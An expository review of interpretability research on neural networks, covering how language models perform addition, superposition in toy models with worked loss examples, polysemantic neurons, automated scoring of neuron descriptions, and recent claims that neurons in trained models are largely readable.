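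In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Using ablation and similar interventions, they found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer matter for arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, such as firing when an operand or the answer lies in a certain range, or when the answer ends in a certain digit. Each neuron raises the scores of all answers that fit its rule. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 90 to 99, another those ending in 5, and a third those that are odd. Only 95 fits all three rules. The researchers called this collection of rules a bag of heuristics.

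Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three language models add all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, the activations for a number combine a linear trend with a few repeating cycles, such as one of length 10 for the units digit and one of length 2 for odd and even. Together these form a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, much like the Clock method in small networks trained on modular addition. On the circle of length 10, for instance, the rotations for 36 and 59 add up to the position of 5, the units digit of 95.

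*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path estimates the answer as near 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

These descriptions are more compatible than they sound. Nikankin's team studied when single neurons fire, while Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the shape of many activations together, partly in the same models. One neuron can fit both. Suppose a neuron receives the cosine of the angle between the sum and 5 on the circle that repeats every 10, and fires only if that cosine exceeds 0.9. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.81, so the neuron fires only for sums that end in 5. Someone studying the neuron would see a rule about the last digit, while someone studying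 the circle would see part of a rotation.

The two paths in Claude also correspond naturally to two circles. On a circle of length 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a noisy reading gives an approximate answer. The circle of length 10 gives the last digit. This does not prove that Claude uses circles to add, but it shows that approximate and exact paths are compatible with rotation.

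Researchers still disagree about whether the models apply one procedure to every pair of numbers or rely on a patchwork of rules that each cover different pairs. Errors could help distinguish the two, since a patchwork should fail on pairs that few rules cover. *The Shape of Addition* favours a continuous geometric code for sums of several numbers, and attributes wrong answers to noise that pushes a value across the boundary between two digits.

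Claude's two paths for addition combine an estimate of the sum with its last digit. This differs from the method children learn, but it can still be a single procedure that works for every pair of numbers. It would count as fractured only if the model had separate machinery for the same sums in different contexts. Kumar and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the two paths and the bag of heuristics as signs of fracture on the grounds that neither is the single correct algorithm for addition.

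*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, provides evidence of reuse. It describes what Goodfire calls a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models. The module works on several circles at once, and each number has a position on each circle. A 2026 jmason.ie blog post about the research, published under the same title, quotes the example of 17, which is 1 on the circle of length 2, 2 on the circle of length 5, 7 on the circle of length 10 and 17 on the circle of length 100. Goodfire introduces the module with a question about which month is six months after August. The same module handles both calendar questions and ordinary sums, and the fracture hypothesis predicts that such shared mechanisms should be rare.

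*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) analyses 44 small transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both, and reports that a model trained on both reused its addition circuits for subtraction.

### Readable rules without a readable whole

A clearer example of a patchwork comes from the board game Othello, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by placing a disc at each end. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves and found that its activations encoded the state of the board. jylin04 and colleagues later found that the model updates this record with many local rules. One rule, which Kumar and colleagues quote, marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent if a player has just moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

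A person can read this rule and test it on new positions, so it is readable by the standard used for curve detectors. The rules of Othello are the same all over the board, but the model has separate versions for particular squares. To predict its behaviour in an unusual position, a researcher would have to know which rules apply and how their effects add up. With just 20 rules, each of which may or may not apply, there are about a million combinations. Each rule is readable, but there may be no short description of the whole model. In the Clock method for modular addition, by contrast, one formula describes what the neurons compute together.

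The architecture probably contributed to the patchwork. The Othello model received each square as an arbitrary token, so unlike a convolutional network, it had no built-in way to apply a rule learned at one square to other squares.

A model can also predict well without representing the law that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits accurately. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

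F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to predict forces, then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The formulas they found made no physical sense and varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

The method tests which rule a model relies on when it learns a related task from limited data. The result is evidence that the transformer had not acquired Newton's law in a form it could reuse. It is weaker evidence that the transformer's internals were disordered. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained the force, and a model could likewise contain a single compact, accurate description of orbits without representing force. A test based on forces would not reveal that description.

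## When does an objective favour packing several features into one neuron?

Polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, make a network hard to read, but they sometimes lower the loss. If the data contain more useful features than a layer has neurons, and each feature is rare, a network that lets features share neurons can outperform one that gives a few features their own neurons and ignores the rest. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

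### Storing more features than dimensions

The input to their model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. In a vision model, one of the numbers might measure how strongly a floppy ear is present. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

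h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed layer. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much feature i matters to the task. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is

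|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

The first term is the signal. The second is interference from other features, which is zero if their directions are at right angles to wᵢ. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features will have some interference.

Without the ReLU, packing several features into one neuron is never worthwhile, and the network represents the m most important features however sparse the data are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

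### Two features in one dimension

We can work out a smaller case by hand. Suppose two equally important features are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network has one dimension and no biases.

If W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second. It makes an error of 1 whenever the second feature is on, so its average loss is p.

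If W = (1, −1), the compressed value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| Features | h | Outputs | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | p² |

Errors occur only when both features are on, so the average loss from sharing the neuron is 2p². This is lower than p, the loss from keeping only one feature, whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 with sharing and 0.10 with one feature. At p = 0.01, the figures are 0.0002 and 0.01.

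The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and notes that the comparison depends on how the network treats the feature it drops. With a bias, the network could output the average value p instead of 0 for that feature, which lowers its loss to p(1 − p). The sharing network without biases then has the lower loss only if p is below one third. The ReLU is also essential, because the best linear readout of h recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

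Whether sharing is better also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². With I = 0.1, sharing gives the lower loss only if p is below about 0.09. With I = 10, the better alternative to sharing is to drop the first feature and give the second the whole dimension, and the threshold is again about 0.09. A feature can therefore be dropped, share a dimension or have one to itself, and features are most likely to share when they are rare and similar in importance. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them, when they trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances.

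This weakens the argument that readable parts must form because they are useful. For the network that computed a total and a difference, the loss was the same for readable and mixed neurons. Here, both features are useful, but the loss is lower when a single neuron represents one with positive values and the other with negative values than when each has its own.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

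Larger toy models often arrange their features in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Separate shapes were at right angles to each other, so features interfered only with others in the same shape.

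A triangle shows why such shapes work. Its three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each pair overlaps by −1/2. If only the first feature is on, the values before the ReLU are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this input from an empty one. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by about +0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. The network uses a small negative bias to suppress this interference and longer feature vectors to compensate.

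Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly a quirk of their model, and later work supports this. In a related model with a quadratic activation function, Scherlis and colleagues found one large block of overlapping features instead of many small shapes. Shi and colleagues report that features in this model share dimensions at the optimum only if their kurtosis is above 3 (the value for a Gaussian), which is a more exact condition than sparsity. For on-or-off features, the probability p of being on must be below about 0.21 or above about 0.79.

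### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

The compressed layer in these experiments has no nonlinear function, so it has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer.

One network had ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each feature can have its own pair, but each neuron then represents several features.

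Another network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. When the features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron was dedicated to one feature. When the features were active 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Between these levels, both kinds of neuron appeared, and the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron looks readable to someone who examines only its strongest activations. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

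### Mixed neurons without a shortage of space

Superposition is only one cause of polysemantic neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic because the features are rotated relative to them. This happens in the total-and-difference network, which has no more features than neurons.

Random starting weights can also cause features to share a neuron. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. At the start of training, several features may happen to be closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there even if sharing isn't useful. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one, even though at least 900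 neurons are unused.

Training can also reach different solutions with the same loss. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used a fixed random projection to compress 512 sparse features into 64 inputs, then trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover them. When they varied only the learning rate, the final losses were the same, but higher rates produced many more neurons that responded to a single feature. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one such neuron each and five had two.

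The single-feature neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its own feature is present. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1 and used a small penalty to bring them gradually towards zero, so that the neurons could begin to activate. This reliably produced networks made mostly of single-feature neurons, without increasing the loss. When the task was to compute absolute values, networks with more single-feature neurons even had a lower loss, although negative starting biases alone were not enough to produce them. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that the objective favoured polysemanticity. However, these networks had twice as many neurons as features, and adding neurons increases the compute needed to run a network.

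### Features that occur together

The basic toy model assumes that features are independent, but in real data some occur together and others exclude each other. Elhage and colleagues found that this affects which features share a dimension. Their networks tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, since the errors caused by both being on at once never arise. They kept features that always occur together at right angles where possible, and side by side otherwise. When there was too little space even for that, the network represented only the sum of the two.

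In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), correlations also made the arrangement more repeatable across training runs. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the patterns of overlap in different runs had an average correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.88 when correlations linked all the classes. Two networks trained on the same data may therefore mix the same features.

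In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Interference between related words helped the network. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" helps the network reconstruct both. The months formed a circle in calendar order, as they do in language models, and with 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning.

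The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. A network that gives every word a direction of length about 1, and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, has a sum of squared weights of about 10,000. A network that uses the correlations can have a sum close to the number of dimensions. This kind of sharing may also be easier to read, because a person can recognise what "December", "Christmas" and "snow" have in common.

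### Storing features and computing with them

Most of these networks only have to reproduce their inputs, but a layer in a real network also computes new features from old ones, which takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied AND features, which are on when two particular inputs are both on. If only a few features are on at once, the number of dimensions needed to store d features grows only with log d. But a design that can compute any list of d AND features in a fixed number of layers needs at least about √(d log d) neurons. This is because specifying an arbitrary list takes about d log d bits, and a layer of m neurons has about m² weights, each of which holds a limited number of bits. A particular list may need fewer neurons.

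It is harder to establish whether training finds such shared computations. Braun and colleagues trained a 50-neuron network to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 outputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs in the target outputs and found that it disappeared without the mixing.

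In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead, it computed all 100, at somewhat reduced strength. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, copying one feature's activation pattern onto the other's neurons made the network output the second feature, which is good evidence that they had identified how the network encodes features.

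A fourth-power loss can favour sharing neurons where squared error does not, because it penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and drop another, with errors of 0 and 1, or share neurons and make an error of 0.8 on both. Dropping a feature gives the lower total under squared error (1 against 1.28), but sharing gives the lower total under the fourth power (0.82 against 1). Other factors also matter, since the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues shared neurons under squared error.

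### Evidence from larger networks

Researchers can count the features in a toy model because they choose them. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so tests of superposition there have to be indirect.

Elhage and colleagues argued that their model fits what researchers had already observed. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges, although later work disputes that superposition explains this. Elhage and colleagues added that, in their experience, the first MLP layer of a language model is also extremely polysemantic. That layer may help distinguish uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each use is rare.

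In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay in the toy model to control how many features it represented. When it represented nearly all of them, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, where m is the number of dimensions the features share. The loss scaled this way because the average squared overlap between many well-spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m.

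They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output layer, which converts the residual stream into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. They then subtracted a part of the loss that does not depend on model size, and the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width therefore nearly halves that remaining loss.

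The match is encouraging but doesn't establish the mechanism. The vectors for 50,000 tokens cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap in the output layer was certain. Even random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The study did not examine features in the middle layers, where most polysemantic neurons are. Wider models also usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should depend on depth.

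Direct counts of polysemantic neurons can be too high. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30% of neurons in GPT-2 for the two classes of a film-review dataset and found an overlap of more than 60%. But both classes consist of film reviews, so the shared neurons may respond to what the reviews have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem with words that have several meanings. A neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks looks polysemantic if a researcher labels the two meanings separately, though it may detect only the word "bank".

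Superposition should also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that causes a wrong answer. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same output. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* tested this in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. As the researchers narrowed a layer near the output, successful attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely. According to Shi and colleagues, this supports the view that superposition is one cause of vulnerability in networks with limited capacity, but does not show that it is the usual cause.

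Elhage and colleagues also predicted that superposition should decrease if unused neurons required no computation, since a network could then replace each polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without using more computation. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this condition than ordinary transformers because they run only some blocks of neurons on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction. No one has measured how many of the polysemantic neurons in a trained model come from superposition and how many from rotation or the accidents of training.

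## How much of a trained model can a person read?

Published estimates of the share of a language model's neurons that people can read range from under 2% to about 90%. The estimates cover different models, but most of the gap comes from how researchers define "readable".

### Scoring a neuron

How readable a neuron seems depends heavily on which activations a researcher looks at. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text. On 50 of them, its activation is 10 and the text is about sailing. On the other 950, its activation is 0.5 and the passages have nothing in common. Someone who reads only the 50 strongest examples will think the neuron responds only to sailing, but sailing accounts for 5% of the active tokens and 51% of the total activation (500 out of 975). Which figure matters depends on whether the weak activations affect the model's output, which a researcher can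 test by ablating them.

Graders must also decide what counts as one thing, and a strict grader may separate sailing from steamships where a lenient one would not. Grading by hand is also slow. Researchers therefore often have one language model write a description of a neuron and another, the judge, test that description on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests. In simulation, the judge uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the judge only has to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those are the activating tokens. Simulation is the hardest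 because the judge must predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as where.

All three tests concern what activates a neuron. Researchers also run causal tests, in which they switch the neuron off or multiply its activation by some factor and check whether the model's output changes as the neuron's description implies.

### The early counts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that strongly activated each neuron with regions that people had labelled as, for example, a lamp or a dog. As a control, they rotated a layer's activations at random, which loses no information, and counted the matches again. Far fewer of the rotated directions matched a labelled concept, so the number of matches depended on the choice of axes.

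Neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than some other directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on the principal components of the activations.

Neurons in language models at first looked much less readable. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. This standard was demanding, because an explanation could identify every relevant passage and still fail by getting the strength of the activations wrong. In the same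 year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* graded neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported more mixed results. It used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognise a chosen feature of the text from the activations of only a few neurons. It probed for more than 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and reported a great deal of interpretable structure, but also many early-layer neurons that each fired for a large collection of unrelated word sequences. These findings are consistent with the low counts, because searching for the best neuron for a given feature finds the readable ones, while the counts also include all the others.

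### Learned features and the random-network control

Results like these led many researchers to switch from studying neurons directly to using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features on a long learned list. In the main experiments of Heap and colleagues, the list had 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, and only 32 features in the whole list could be active on any token. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, someone would have to describe 262,144 features.

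The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, so the list of features leaves out some of the model's computation. A concept may also be split among several features. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page by the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, mentions that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models.

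Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores for feature descriptions are evidence that a model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies have learned nothing from text, so if descriptions of their features also score well, a high score can't be evidence of learned computation.

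The trained and randomised versions had similar scores in many settings, and for the largest model their fuzzing scores overlapped. But scores fell nearly to chance in a further control, where the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

That control suggests why random networks do so well. If each token always enters the network as the same vector, later activations still depend on which token it was, even if every weight is random. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on one particular word. The description "fires on this word" is short and accurate, and it will pass a test on new text.

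The trained and randomised networks did differ in how many different tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all of a feature's activation falls on one token and ln 8 ≈ 2.1 nats when it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

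In the smaller Pythia models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess also found clear differences. But the gap narrowed in larger models, which are the ones people most want to read. The warning also applies to descriptions of neurons, because researchers score them with the same tests.

### A circuit made of ordinary neurons

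In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by testing causal effects. They asked how many neurons a model needs to perform a particular task, and whether it would need fewer sparse autoencoder features.

An MLP layer computes the activations of its neurons, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of that result, but only the activations have a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues' first change was to use the activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

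The task was subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", or make the verb agree with its subject when other words separated them, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The measure of success, m, was the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.

Switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take far too long, so the team estimated each neuron's contribution:

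A(v) = Δv × ∂m/∂v

Here Δv is how much the activation of neuron v changes when the subject switches between singular and plural, and the second factor is how fast m changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation differs by 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to m, its estimated contribution is 0.6.

The estimate can go badly wrong in a deep network because the slope changes as the activation changes. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over many steps between the two sentences, which is slow and noisy. The team instead used RelP, which freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at the values they took for each sentence. The remaining computation is linear, so its slope is constant. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP gives each half the credit. The team used these simplifications only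 to rank the neurons, and ran the final test on the original model.

In that test, the researchers kept the highest-ranked neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

F = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. The team also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, to check that the rest of the network could not do the task alone.

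About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the sparse autoencoder features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so the circuit uses at most 0.04% of them. However, the circuit leaves out the attention heads, which have to carry information about the subject to the verb's position. It also has many more connections than neurons. When the team kept only the strongest connections between the top 1,000 neurons, it needed around 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

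A second experiment tested what such neurons do in a version of Llama tuned for chat. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An automatic search found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state.

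Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 similar questions.

This is much stronger evidence than a good description score, because the researchers predicted the effects of their interventions. But it covers only 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons (9%), which the researchers chose because their descriptions made sense. Some of those descriptions still fit loosely. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

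### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers were wrong to move away from neurons. He claims that the classic examples of polysemantic neurons misled the field, himself included, and that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks.

Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times and asking what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

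The new label makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it fires for the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. These examples are good evidence for the new label, because an ingenious observer can find something in common between almost any two objects, but a label invented that way would usually fail on a third.

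On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their shared feature. That is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects Vs. If the V were all that mattered, a plain V drawn on a blank background should activate the neuron about as strongly as a cat's face does. The tests of curve detectors used artificial curves for the same purpose.

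Cammarata also revisits the circuit that first suggested superposition. He and Chris Olah had found a car feature in InceptionV1 whose weights spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that he never saw another circuit of that kind and knows of no published one. This undermines an important piece of evidence from a real network, but it does not affect the toy-model results of Elhage and colleagues, in which features share neurons and this sharing lowers the loss.

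### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of the original InceptionV1 contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer are easy to interpret.

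If the count is right, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to read, since the new layer has no more room. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, rather than becoming less coherent, as expected if small networks saved space by packing unrelated features together. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

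Both results fit the evidence that architecture and training can change how readable neurons are even when the task stays the same. They are weaker evidence about language models. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are closely related, so a small network can stop distinguishing two kinds of car with little loss in performance. Language contains far more rare features that have no obvious broader category to replace them.

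Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it acquires new responses related to the ones it already has. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

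The history explains how these responses came together. Superposition would explain why they share a neuron: they rarely occur at the same time. But such an explanation is not always a readable description in the sense used for curve detectors. Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to "iy" could not have predicted that it would fire on "do it yourself". A person can predict the neuron's behaviour from the full list of responses, but the list may be long, and it grows with every new branch.

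### From 1.7% to 90%

The figure that attracted most attention comes from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model. Neurons in current models usually have the form

h = SiLU(g) × u, with SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

where g (the gate) and u are two different weighted sums of the same inputs. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7, and with u = −2 it is −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only −0.3 when u is 2. Such a neuron can therefore be strongly positive in one context and strongly negative in another, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

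Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI's figure counts neurons for which an explanation predicted more than half of the variance in activation, while the Qwen figure counts neurons judged to have one main job. The figures also come from different models and tools.

According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The model's weights have not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. That leaves at most about 20 percentage points for any real difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B.

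Cammarata says the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He doesn't think the exact figure matters much, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the study of modular addition, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In his view, several of its examples still look polysemantic, and it doesn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. The essay's answer is that why things share a neuron matters more than how many do. This is a fair reply if the question is whether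 networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict from one label what a neuron will do.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. His employer, Goodfire, is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the result. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

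### The technical paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts. Their claims are more exact than the essay's, and they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

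They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on every token, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that would be an extra 0.058 nats, or about 6% less probability on the correct token on average. The strongest 7.8% of activations thus account for most of the experts' contribution to the model's predictions, which supports the practice of concentrating on them.

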